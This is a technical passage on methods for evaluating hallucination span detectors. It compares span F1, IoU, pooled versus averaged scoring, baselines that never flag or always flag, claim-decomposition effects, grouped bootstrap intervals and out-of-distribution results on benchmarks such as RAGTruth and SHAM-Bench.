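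The last column shows the scores when Belikova and Rykov kept a single character of each reference span as the prediction. These predictions cover 3.1% of the annotated characters on average, yet Span Coverage F1 is 1.000, while IoU is 0.031. A developer could therefore raise Span Coverage F1 without improving the detector. If detector B cut its prediction from characters 11–50 to character 30 alone, its Span Coverage F1 would rise from 0 to 1. Belikova and Rykov advise reporting Span Coverage F1 only alongside character F1 or IoU when the extent of the marked text matters.

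Boundary disagreement does not excuse every mismatch between predicted and annotated spans. Huang and Lane attribute many of GPT-5-mini's apparent errors on SHAM-Bench to boundary disagreement, because the model marked at least part of most annotated spans. But when the model marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the annotated ones, and when it marked too little, they were on average 31 words shorter. A difference of 23 words is usually a sentence or more, much larger than the difference between "1937" and "in 1937".

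### A rough human reference

On English Mu-SHROOM, an average annotator has a character F1 of 0.653 against the annotators' majority, which gives a rough idea of what a good detector score is. GPT-5-mini's score of 0.642 on this part of SHAM-Bench is close to that, though it looks mediocre by itself. The comparison is rough because Huang and Lane computed the model's score on tokens and gave it different source material.

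A detector can score higher than individual annotators because taking the majority cancels out individual habits. The best English system in the Mu-SHROOM competition, from the team iai_MSU, had an IoU of 0.65, against 0.561 for the removed annotators. An annotator who always includes the preposition before a date will lose points on every date, while a detector can learn or imitate what most people do. Several teams combined the answers of multiple models to imitate a crowd of annotators.

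The figure is also specific to one dataset's selection of answers and marking rules, so it doesn't apply to RAGTruth. Careless annotators lower the average too. An evaluator with at least three sets of marks per response can compute the equivalent figure for their own data, which is better than using this one.

IoU also depends on how the annotators' marks are merged. Mu-SHROOM's IoU uses the characters that a majority marked. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in the same series, on errors in text about images, and defines IoU using every character that anyone marked. The table above shows that this change alone can move the IoU from 0.561 to 0.462 on the same human marks. IoU scores from the two competitions would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks were the same.

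### From one response to a whole test set

For a single response, IoU and character F1 carry the same information. Write i for the overlap |P ∩ G| and s for the sum |P| + |G|. Then F1 = 2i/s. The union has s − i characters, because the sum counts the overlap twice, so IoU = i/(s − i). Substituting gives

IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 2/3, as in the example of detectors A and B, corresponds to an IoU of 1/2. The detector with the higher F1 on a response also has the higher IoU. Huang and Lane use this to justify reporting only F1, since they expect IoU to rank detectors similarly.

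That expectation can fail when an evaluator averages scores over responses. Suppose detector C marks one hallucination perfectly and misses another, while detector D gets both partly right.

| | F1 on response 1 | F1 on response 2 | Mean F1 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detector D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Detector D has the higher mean F1, but C has the higher mean IoU. An F1 of 0.60 corresponds to an IoU of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, while scores of 0 and 1 are the same on both measures, so averaging IoU favors detectors with uneven results. For the same reason, a published average can't be converted from one score to the other. The annotators' mean F1 of 0.653 would convert to an IoU of 0.485, but their actual mean IoU was 0.561.

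Instead of averaging, the evaluator can pool the counts by adding up the overlapping, predicted and annotated characters over the whole test set, then compute the score once from the totals. Pooled F1 and pooled IoU always rank detectors in the same order, because the conversion formula holds for the totals.

Pooling characters across responses gives long errors more weight. For example, one response might contain an invented passage of 200 characters and another a wrong year, "1937", of four characters. A detector that marks only the long passage has a pooled F1 of 0.99, while one that marks only the year has 0.04. Averaging F1 over the two responses gives both detectors 0.50. If a wrong date can do as much damage as an invented paragraph, the average is the fairer summary.

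Pooling can also change a study's conclusion. When the reference widened from majority to union, the IoU of Mu-SHROOM's annotators fell by 0.10 if averaged per response but barely changed, from 0.455 to 0.461, if pooled.

Papers don't always say whether they pool all responses to compute F1 or average the F1 scores of individual responses, but a reader can often tell from precision and recall. Pooled F1 equals the harmonic mean of pooled precision and recall, but averaged F1 generally doesn't equal the harmonic mean of averaged precision and recall. In SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane report a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.642 for GPT-5-mini on Mu-SHROOM. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.69, not 0.642, so SHAM-Bench averages F1 per response.

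### Clean responses and the detector that never flags anything

Averaging per response requires a score for every response, but if neither the annotators nor the detector marked anything, |P| and |G| are both zero, and F1 and IoU become zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to choose a value. When a response has no annotated spans, Mu-SHROOM gives an IoU of 1 if the detector also marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Few of Mu-SHROOM's responses lack annotated spans, so the rule has little effect there, but it can determine most of the score in a benchmark where most responses have none.

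SHAM-Bench's metric section doesn't state a rule, but the paper's results imply the same one. Huang and Lane report that Qwen3-4B, a small language model used as a judge, averaged a span F1 of 0.13 on examples without annotated hallucinations, and 0.67 when it reasoned first. These examples contain no annotated characters to find, so F1 is 0 whenever the detector marks anything. The averages can be above zero only if an empty prediction scores above zero, and an average of 0.67 requires that score to be at least 0.67. The natural value is 1. If it is 1, the average is the share of these examples in which the detector marked nothing, so Qwen3-4B flagged 87% of them without reasoning and 33% with it.

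The share of clean responses in RAGTruth confirms this. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 160 hallucinated and 715 clean responses in the question-answering test set. The total of 875 matches SHAM-Bench's count. If clean responses always scored zero, a perfect detector could score at most 160/875 = 0.183, but LettuceDetect scores 0.833.

A program that never flags anything gets 1 on the 715 clean responses and 0 on the other 160, so it averages 715/875 = 0.817. LettuceDetect's 0.833 is only 0.016 higher, so it is not strong evidence of accurate span detection. Over 875 responses, that difference equals the score from about 14 perfectly marked responses. The results of the same calculation for the other two parts of RAGTruth are below.

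| RAGTruth test part | Clean responses | Never flags | LettuceDetect | Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | FAVA | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 715 of 875 | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.695 | 0.603 |
| Summaries | 696 of 900 | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.835 | 0.761 | 0.541 |
| Data records | 321 of 900 | 0.357 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.243 | 0.528 |

On summaries, LettuceDetect does worse than the program that does nothing, and FAVA does worse than that program on all three parts. Data records, where most responses contain a hallucination, are the only part on which LettuceDetect, the Llama 2 model and GPT-5-mini all clearly beat the program that does nothing.

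The table shows that the averaged score on this test set mostly reflects how often a detector flags nothing. Flagging a single word in a clean response loses a full point, as much as missing every error in a hallucinated one. RAGTruth's annotators also overlooked many hallucinations, so some of the penalized flags are probably correct. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is useless on questions.

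The average also cannot distinguish very different detectors. Let f be the share of clean responses that a detector flags and h its mean F1 on the hallucinated ones. Its score on the question-answering part is

score = (715 × (1 − f) + 160 × h) / 875

Detectors that behave quite differently in use could all score 0.833. One might never flag a clean response but have an F1 of 0.09 on the hallucinated responses. Another might flag 10% of the clean responses and have an F1 of 0.53 on the hallucinated ones. A third might flag 20% of the clean responses and mark nearly every error perfectly. We can't tell from the published average which of these LettuceDetect resembles.

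The rule also affects training. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to mark spans, rewarding each response by its span F1 and giving a reward of 1 for an empty list on a clean response. The training method favors outputs that score above the average of several attempts at the same response. An empty list is easier to get right than an exact span, so the model drifted towards marking nothing. Precision stayed high and recall fell as training went on. Halving the strength of the training signal from clean responses raised average recall from 0.473 to 0.512 and lowered precision slightly. Choosing a detector's threshold by its average F1 on mostly clean data will also push the detector towards marking fewer spans.

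SHROOM-Visions had a milder version of the problem. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of its test items, depending on the language, had no annotated hallucination, but the competing systems marked nothing in 30.7% to 46.0%. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), one team's account of its system, reports that the official baseline averaged 0.1854 on each of the competition's three scores. A program that marks nothing would get the same average on all three, because it would score 1 on every clean item and 0 on the rest. However, the overview's definition of IoU gives 1.0 to items with "empty predictions or references", which, read literally, would give such a program 1.0 on every item. The baseline's low score suggests that the scoring program used a more sensible rule, which is a good reason to check the code instead of relying on the description.

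The organizers concluded that future evaluations could score clean items separately. *SpanCalib-VLM*, the paper on one competing system, already did so. It reports an IoU of 0.39 on the English evaluation data and 0.91 on the clean responses alone, so the system wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean responses. If between 15.5% and 25.5% of the English items were clean, its IoU on the hallucinated ones must have been between about 0.21 and 0.29, much lower than the overall 0.39. Readers can calculate this range only because the paper reported the clean score separately.

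### Pooled scores on RAGTruth

A pooled score needs no rule for empty predictions. A response with no annotated spans affects the score only if the detector marks something in it, and a detector that never flags anything scores zero.

Published pooled scores on RAGTruth are much lower than SHAM-Bench's averages. Kovács and colleagues report a span F1 of 0.574 for the KR Labs detector, with a precision of 0.601 and a recall of 0.548. The F1 matches the harmonic mean of these two figures to within rounding, as a pooled score should. Su and colleagues also pool their scores, and their best trained model reached 0.576 on summaries, 0.548 on questions and 0.626 on data records. OpenAI's o3, prompted as a judge, reached 0.485, 0.499 and 0.552, in the same order.

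LettuceDetect's score of 0.833 and the newer KR Labs detector's 0.574 can't be compared directly because they come from different formulas and, in part, different responses. When both detectors only have to identify which RAGTruth responses contain a hallucination, the KR Labs detector scores higher, with an F1 of 0.818 against LettuceDetect's 0.792.

Pooling weights each false alarm by the number of characters it covers, so a detector could put a short wrong flag in hundreds of clean responses and lose little precision. A user who has to look at every flag would notice them all. Reports of the pooled score should therefore include the number of clean responses that the detector flagged.

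### Graded labels

All these scores treat a character as either hallucinated or not. Mu-SHROOM also has a score that accounts for disagreement among annotators. For each character, Vázquez and colleagues compute the share of annotators who marked it. They then compare these shares with the detector's probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 when the two rankings are opposite to 1 when they are identical.

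Suppose ten people annotate the bridge answer. All of them mark "1937", and two also include the word "in". The year then has a share of 1.0, the preposition 0.2 and the rest of the answer 0. A detector that gives the year a probability of 0.9, the preposition 0.3 and everything else 0 has a correlation of 1. It would have the same correlation if it gave them 0.09 and 0.03 instead, because only the order counts. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a probability of 0.9 is right nine times in ten, although the organizers describe it as a measure of calibration. An evaluator who needs accurate probabilities has to check them separately.

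Correlation and IoU can differ widely for the same system. The team ATLANTIS won the Spanish part of the competition with an IoU of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.01, while HausaNLP's English system had a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of only 0.03. A detector can get a result like HausaNLP's if it ranks characters reasonably well but almost all its probabilities fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A new threshold might then improve its IoU, but this can't be seen from the IoU alone.

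Clean responses need a special rule here too, because their annotated values are all identical and can't be ranked. Mu-SHROOM gives a correlation of 1 if the detector assigns the same probability to every token and 0 otherwise. A detector whose probabilities vary between 0.01 and 0.02 across a clean response therefore gets 0, even though it would flag nothing at any sensible threshold, so clean responses are better left out of this score.

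### Which scores to report

The main figure for a span detector should be pooled character F1, reported with precision and recall. It gives no credit for flagging nothing and doesn't depend on a rule for empty predictions. Two further figures make up for its weaknesses. The mean character F1 over hallucinated responses alone gives a short wrong date the same weight as a long invented passage, and the share of clean responses with at least one flag shows how often the detector raises a false alarm. IoU adds no information to pooled F1, so it is worth computing only to compare results with papers that use it.

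Span Coverage F1 is a useful addition when annotators tend to mark whole phrases and the detector marks single words. A low character F1 with a high Span Coverage F1 then indicates that the detector's marks are narrow but in the right places. Reporting the average length of predicted and annotated spans would also show whether a detector's marks have been shortened to raise its score. A held-out annotator's score belongs in the same table if the dataset keeps each annotator's marks, as does the rank correlation if the detector outputs probabilities.

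Any score averaged over clean and hallucinated responses should appear next to the score of a detector that never flags anything. The paper must also state the unit (characters, tokens or words), how it merges annotations from different annotators, and what score an empty prediction gets on a clean response. Without these details, another team cannot reproduce the score.

Small differences in score should be reported with a confidence interval, usually computed by bootstrap. This method draws responses at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a sample as large as the original, then recomputes the score. It repeats this many times. The sampling should use whole responses, because the characters within a response are not independent. In SHROOM-Visions, which has about 1,200 test items per language, the leading English system ranked anywhere from first to tenth across 25,000 bootstrap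 samples on the score that also requires the right type of error. LettuceDetect's lead of 0.016 over a program that does nothing was measured on a smaller test set, of 875 items.

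## Comparing detectors that label different units

LettuceDetect returns spans, MiniCheck returns a verdict on each sentence, and many LLM judges return one verdict on the whole response. To compare all three, an evaluator has to convert the spans and sentence verdicts to response-level verdicts, because the common unit can't be finer than the coarsest output.

### Merging labels upward

Huang and Lane score detectors on sentences as well as spans. For sentence *j* of a response, their rule is

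z_j = 1 if at least one marked span overlaps sentence *j*, and 0 otherwise.

They use this rule to convert both the annotators' spans and the detector's spans into labels, then compute F1 on those labels. Kovács and colleagues extend the rule to whole responses, counting an answer as flagged if the detector marks at least one span in it.

The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, from verdicts to spans. If a judge rejects the bridge answer, an evaluator could treat the whole answer as one span, but only 4 of its 57 characters are hallucinated. The correct verdict would then get a character F1 of 2 × 4 / (57 + 4) = 0.13, and the low score would come entirely from the conversion. Huang and Lane therefore leave the sentence checkers MiniCheck and AlignScore out of their span results.

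Merging span labels into sentence labels also discards information, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence positive. In the bridge answer, a detector that marks the correct date, "1978", gets the same sentence-level credit as one that marks the error, "1937". On Mu-SHROOM, the five detectors that return spans score between 0.435 and 0.642 on span F1, but between 0.788 and 0.944 on sentence F1.

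The choice of unit can also change which detector scores better. Across all of SHAM-Bench, the Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth scores higher than GPT-5-mini on spans (0.518 against 0.498) but lower on sentences (0.638 against 0.691). This is consistent with GPT-5-mini's tendency to flag the right passage but mark the wrong start and end of the error.

Merging also hurts fine-grained detectors, because their false alarms add up. Suppose a sentence checker wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, independently of one another. It will flag 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% of clean responses that are ten sentences long. A token classifier has even more chances for false alarms. The evaluator can compensate by choosing a separate threshold for responses, such as flagging a response only if its highest token-level hallucination probability exceeds 0.8.

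### Claim scores depend on how the text was split

Some detectors split a response into claims and then check each one, so their scores depend on the split. One program might divide the bridge answer into two claims: the bridge opened in 1937, and it closed for repairs in 1978. One of the two is supported. Another program might divide the same answer into six: there was a bridge, it opened, it opened in 1937, it closed, it closed for repairs, and it closed in 1978. With the same checker, five of the six are supported.

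In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how the method of splitting a text into claims affects its FActScore, the percentage of those claims that a knowledge source supports. They split 500 biographies from each of 12 language models with seven methods, which produced between 20 and 44 claims per biography on average. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

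Most of that range comes from one method based on a grammatical parser. Without it, the range shrinks to 33.0–35.3%. About 14% of the method's claims weren't supported by the sentence they came from. For example, it produced the claim that "the bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. The method also moved GPT-4 from first to third in the model ranking, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support before checking the rest against the evidence.

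A shared splitter doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may suit one checker better than another. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that different checkers were most confident on claims of different sizes. One checker built on Llama 7B did best with claims that combined two facts. Confidence is only a stand-in for accuracy, but the two were strongly correlated in these experiments (0.88).

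An evaluator can score claim extraction separately from the verdicts. *EAVer* (2026) pairs each predicted claim with at most one reference claim by similarity of wording, then computes an F1 score from the pairs. Extra claims lower precision, and missing ones lower recall. *EAVer* then scores the verdicts on the matched claims. The extraction score is somewhat noisy because a correct claim in unusual wording can fail to match, but it reveals large differences between extractors. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests the checking of claims in peer reviews, three extractors produced 739, 923 and 2,464 claims for comparison with the same reference set.

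To compare claim-level detectors with other kinds, Belikova and Rykov suggest converting claim verdicts to sentence labels, marking a sentence positive if any claim from it is unsupported. This keeps the number of scored items constant, but the detector will still miss an unsupported claim if the splitter omits it.

### The always-flag baseline

Once all detectors label responses, their F1 scores need a baseline. Suppose a share *p* of the responses contain a hallucination and a program flags every response. Its precision is *p*, because that share of its flags is right, and its recall is 1. Therefore

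F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

If a share *p* of the responses contain hallucinations, a program that flags a random share *q* of all responses has an expected precision of about *p* and a recall of about *q*. Its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with *q* and is therefore highest when the program flags every response. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about the items always gets its best expected F1 by flagging all of them. Choosing a threshold by F1 can therefore push a weak detector towards flagging everything.

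In the KR Labs code test set, 50.3% of the answers contain a hallucination (p = 0.503), so the baseline is 1.006 / 1.503 = 0.67. Kovács and colleagues tested four detectors that give a verdict on the whole answer. The last column of the table is recall × p × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p)), and rounding in the other figures makes it uncertain by about two percentage points.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
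|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | about 100% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.66 | about 81% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 | about 87% |
| Lynx-8B | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | about 68% |

None of the four detectors beats the program that flags everything. MiniCheck reached an F1 of 0.67 by flagging practically every answer, right or wrong. HHEM flagged clean answers about as often as hallucinated ones. Lynx did separate the two groups slightly, flagging 73% of hallucinated answers and about 68% of clean ones, but it has the lowest F1, so ranking by F1 alone would put MiniCheck ahead of it.

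These detectors were built mainly to compare prose with documents, and code is a hard case for them. A correct patch contains lines that don't appear anywhere in the repository. According to Kovács and colleagues, the detectors usually flagged such lines as unsupported instead of checking whether they followed from the developer's request. This result is weak evidence of how the same detectors perform on summaries.

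The baseline, which is the F1 a detector would get by flagging every response, varies widely between test sets. About 35% of the responses in RAGTruth's test set contain a hallucination, which gives a baseline of 0.52, so the KR Labs detector's response F1 of 0.818 is well above it. The same detector scores 0.966 on PsiloQA, but according to Huang and Lane, 96% of PsiloQA's English training examples contain a hallucination. If the test set is similar, flagging every response would score 0.98, slightly higher than the detector.

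Averaging F1 over responses changes how the score for flagging every sentence is calculated. The older summaries in SHAM-Bench average about 20 words, so most are probably a single sentence, and 91% of them contain a hallucination. A program that flags every sentence would get an F1 of 1 on each hallucinated one-sentence summary and 0 on each clean one, for an average of about 0.91. A detector trained on PsiloQA that flags nearly everything has the best sentence-level score on these summaries, 0.906.

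### Correct verdicts with the wrong spans

A detector that returns spans can also score well at classifying whole responses without locating the errors in them. The next table shows results on the KR Labs code set for LettuceDetect-large, two large open-weight models used as judges, and three detectors that KR Labs trained on its own data.

| Detector | Response F1 | Span F1 | Span precision | Span recall |
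|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.684 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.373 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 0.691 | 0.212 | 0.135 | 0.501 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra as judge | 0.700 | 0.216 | 0.132 | 0.589 |
| KR Labs, mmBERT token classifier | 0.770 | 0.508 | 0.619 | 0.430 |
| KR Labs, LFM 8B span extractor | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.531 | 0.485 |
| KR Labs, Qwen 2B span extractor | 0.835 | 0.602 | 0.596 | 0.609 |

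LettuceDetect-large has a response F1 of 0.684, only 0.015 above the always-flag baseline. Almost 89% of the characters it marks as hallucinated are actually correct, so a developer who checked the marked code would usually find nothing wrong there. It also misses 63% of the hallucinated characters. Response F1 doesn't measure these errors because it counts a mark anywhere in a hallucinated answer as a success.

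The two judges' response scores are within 0.08 of the mmBERT classifier's, but their span scores are less than half of its span score. Even between trained detectors, one score doesn't predict the other. The mmBERT and LFM detectors are level on spans, but LFM scores 0.04 higher on responses.

If a comparison has to score whole responses, the evaluator can still check localization for the detectors that return spans. A simple way is to count a hallucinated response as caught only if at least one predicted span overlaps an annotated one. Reporting this stricter recall next to ordinary recall shows how often a detector flagged a hallucinated response but marked only the wrong text.

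### Conditions for a fair comparison

Even after their labels are converted, detectors should be compared on the same responses and with the same evidence. KR Labs trained its mmBERT classifier on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and its Qwen detector on inputs of up to 32,768. Code examples often come with long evidence, so part of the gap between the two may reflect how much each could read. Truncating the evidence can also cause false alarms. In a small test by Kovács and colleagues, LLM judges took a function's absence from truncated evidence as a sign that it was invented.

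Detectors that check claims separately are especially sensitive to the evidence they use. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports large gains from splitting a claim when the checker had evidence matched to each part. When the checker had evidence only for the claim as a whole, the gains shrank or turned into losses. If one detector runs its own searches and another reads a fixed document, comparing them measures the search as well as the detectors.

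Access to the generating model matters just as much. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on whole responses from 17 datasets. The study generated each response once and stored it with five more samples, the token probabilities and the model's activations. Each detector used only the stored material that its type of access allowed.

Detectors with more access to the model didn't reliably score higher. For responses from Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for detectors that read only text, 0.665 for those that used token probabilities and 0.659 for those that used activations. Individual detectors differed much more. MIND and CCS, which both used activations, scored 0.755 and 0.567. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so small differences deserve little weight. Results should still be grouped by access, because a developer who can use a model only through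 an API can't run MIND.

Every detector should also get the same data for setting its threshold, and none of that data should come from the test set. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and used the same split throughout. Some detectors learned from labelled training examples and others used none, so a comparison should state what each one learned from. Tuning on very little data can lower a detector's score. Huang and Lane optimized GPT-5-mini's prompt with five examples per task. Its span F1 fell from 0.402 to 0.364 on questions without a source, but rose from 0.495 to 0.532 on summaries.

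Finally, the publication has to state the rule for combining token, sentence or claim predictions into a response label. One rule flags a response if any token is marked, and another flags it if the average token probability is above 0.5. These rules can disagree on the same output. For the bridge answer, a token classifier might give "1937" a hallucination probability of 0.95 and every other word 0.02. The first rule would flag the answer, but the second would not.

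### Confidence intervals that resample source documents

Even under fair conditions, one detector can lead another by chance. The bootstrap from the previous section resamples whole responses, but responses to the same source aren't independent either. FaithBench has 750 summaries of only 75 articles. If one article contains a confusing table, a detector may misjudge all ten summaries of that article. The evaluator should therefore resample articles.

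The comparison should also be paired, meaning that both detectors are scored on the same sample each time. Hard documents then lower both scores and largely cancel out in the difference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw source documents at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many documents as the test set.
2. Include all responses to each drawn document, with both detectors' outputs. A document drawn twice counts twice.
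3. Compute the full score for each detector, such as pooled F1, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of a 95% interval.

*SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, follows this procedure with 5,000 samples of source images. It also notes that the bootstrap function in SciPy, a standard Python library, does not detect which records belong together, so the user has to supply the grouping.

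An invented example shows how much the grouping can matter. Two detectors judge ten responses to each of four documents, and each detector's score is its share of correct verdicts.

| Document | A correct | B correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Total | 32 of 40 | 26 of 40 | +6 |

Detector A leads by 6/40 = 0.15. Suppose that on eight of the 40 responses only one detector is correct, A on seven and B on one. Resampling the responses individually gives a 95% interval for the lead from 0.025 to 0.275, which suggests that A is better.

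Resampling documents gives a different answer. There are 4^4 = 256 equally likely samples, few enough to list. Drawing documents 2, 2, 3 and 4, for instance, gives a difference of (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/40 = 0.025. Across all 256 samples, the 95% interval is −0.05 to 0.45, so the data don't establish that A is better. Nearly all of A's lead comes from document 1, and 32% of the samples leave that document out. Four documents are far too few for a real evaluation, but the calculation is the same with 75.

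The effect is usually smaller in practice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research ideas, uses 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups, where the comparisons in each group share the same background literature. Resampling groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking unchanged. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap over questions to test a hallucination detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. The detector's lead over one baseline was statistically significant in all six combinations of dataset and model, but its leads over the other two were significant in only four and three.

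A formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) helps in planning a test set. With *m* responses per document, grouping multiplies the variance of the difference by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the differences between the detectors are within a document. If it were 0.2 in FaithBench, the factor would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 750 summaries would be worth about 268 independent ones. Adding more summaries of the same 75 articles could never raise that number above 75/0.2 = 375, so money for further annotation is better spent on new articles.

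## Testing a detector on data unlike its training data

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change if the evaluator drew other documents from the same source, but not from a different one. Most published scores come from in-distribution tests, on data produced in the same way as the detector's training data. A company that installs the detector usually has different documents, newer language models and different errors to detect.

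### What a held-out split keeps the same

Developers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another. RAGTruth's standard split has 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. The test responses are new to the detector, but they came from the same six language models and the same three kinds of prompt as the training responses, and annotators in the same project marked them under the same rules. Hallucinations are also similarly common in both sets, appearing in about 45% of the training responses and 35% of the test responses.

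Belikova and Rykov express this limit in a formula. They treat a benchmark B as a combination of examples, origin of errors, unit of labelling, label set, annotation rule and metric. A detector d's score, S(d; B), is the average of the metric over examples drawn from B. A held-out split of B estimates S(d; B) well but doesn't estimate the detector's score on any other benchmark.

A detector can also rely on patterns specific to one dataset. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ranked RAGTruth's test responses by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.664, or 0.712 on the question-answering part. A detector that had learned to use length would keep this advantage on the held-out split but could lose it in another product. Their own detector depends little on length, since its AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length.

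### SHAM-Bench with and without RAGTruth

SHAM-Bench tests the same detectors on data from six datasets, so it can show how well a detector works on data unlike its training data. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 model were trained on RAGTruth. The PsiloQA detector, a token classifier, was trained on the English part of PsiloQA, and FAVA was trained on passages with inserted errors. GPT-5-mini is a judge that reasons before answering. The scores are span F1, averaged over responses.

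| Test data | PsiloQA detector | LettuceDetect | Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | FAVA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three RAGTruth parts, mean | 0.071 | 0.714 | 0.785 | 0.566 | 0.557 |
| FaithBench | 0.225 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.387 |
| FAVABench | 0.210 | 0.242 | 0.327 | 0.235 | 0.260 |
| HalluEntity | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.244 | 0.525 |
| Mu-SHROOM | 0.556 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.642 |
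| Zhou, summaries | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.357 | 0.228 | 0.514 |
| Zhou, translations | 0.216 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| Six other parts, mean | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.366 | 0.315 | 0.461 |
| Published overall score | 0.239 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.381 | 0.498 |

The Llama 2 model has a higher published overall score than GPT-5-mini, 0.518 to 0.498. But RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the examples and 37% of the weight in that score. On the six parts from other datasets, GPT-5-mini averages 0.46 and the Llama 2 model 0.37, and GPT-5-mini scores higher on every part except FAVABench. Averaging by task, as Huang and Lane do, gives the same two averages after rounding.

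The drop in the Llama 2 model's score, from 0.785 on RAGTruth to 0.366 on the other data, exaggerates how badly the model generalizes. The datasets differ in difficulty, and RAGTruth has many responses without hallucinations, which raise the score of any detector that marks little text. GPT-5-mini's score also drops, from 0.557 to 0.461. Comparing the two detectors on the same data is more informative. The Llama 2 model leads by 0.23 on RAGTruth and trails by 0.09 on the other data.

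The SHAM-Bench detectors also differ in size and design, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their training data. Rykov and colleagues removed these differences by training one model, mmBERT, on different datasets. After training on English PsiloQA, it had an IoU of 0.72 on PsiloQA's own English test set, 0.59 on Mu-SHROOM, 0.31 on HalluEntity and 0.14 on FAVABench. After training on RAGTruth's questions, it had an IoU of 0.40 on Mu-SHROOM, 0.28 on HalluEntity and 0.14 on FAVABench.

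The fall is smallest on Mu-SHROOM, probably because it is the dataset most similar to PsiloQA. Both use questions about Wikipedia pages, and the PsiloQA team deliberately used the models that had written Mu-SHROOM's answers. Mu-SHROOM is therefore only partly an outside dataset. PsiloQA's advantage over RAGTruth in this experiment may also come from size, since PsiloQA's English part has almost 23,000 examples and RAGTruth's question-answering part has about 5,000.

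### How training data affects the number of flags

Huang and Lane looked for the cause by comparing the share of each response that is hallucinated with the share that a detector marks. In RAGTruth's training summaries, the hallucinated share is usually low. The Llama 2 model trained on them also marks little text in FaithBench and the Zhou summaries, where the hallucinated share is higher, so it misses errors. The PsiloQA detector was trained on examples of which 96% contain hallucinations, and it flags too much text in datasets where hallucinations are rare.

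The PsiloQA detector flags at least 91% of the clean responses to RAGTruth's questions. Of the 875 responses, 715 are clean, and each clean response left unmarked scores a full point. The detector averages 0.072, which is a total of 63 points, so it can't have left more than 63 clean responses unmarked. By the same calculation, it flags at least 93% of the clean summaries.

A simplified case explains why prevalence in training has this effect. Suppose a detector gives each response a probability of containing a hallucination, and these probabilities are accurate at the training prevalence π. Now the prevalence changes to π′ and everything else stays the same. If *p* is the detector's probability, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the correct new odds are

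new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

With π = 0.96, as in PsiloQA's English training data, and π′ = 160/875 = 0.18, as in RAGTruth's questions, the multiplier is about 0.0093. A response that the detector rates at 0.96 then has only a 0.18 probability of being hallucinated. A response is more likely than not to be hallucinated only if the detector's output exceeds 0.991, so the usual threshold of 0.5 flags far too many responses.

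This correction is exact only if hallucinated and clean responses each look the same in both datasets, which is rarely true. An evaluator can compare F1 or IoU with a score that needs no threshold to see whether the threshold is badly placed or the detector fails to recognize the errors. Rykov and colleagues report one such score, average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. When they added RAGTruth to the PsiloQA training data, average precision on HalluEntity rose from 0.56 to 0.63, but IoU fell from 0.31 to 0.26. The detector marked characters less accurately even though it ranked them better. This would happen if RAGTruth's many clean responses had lowered all the detector's probabilities.

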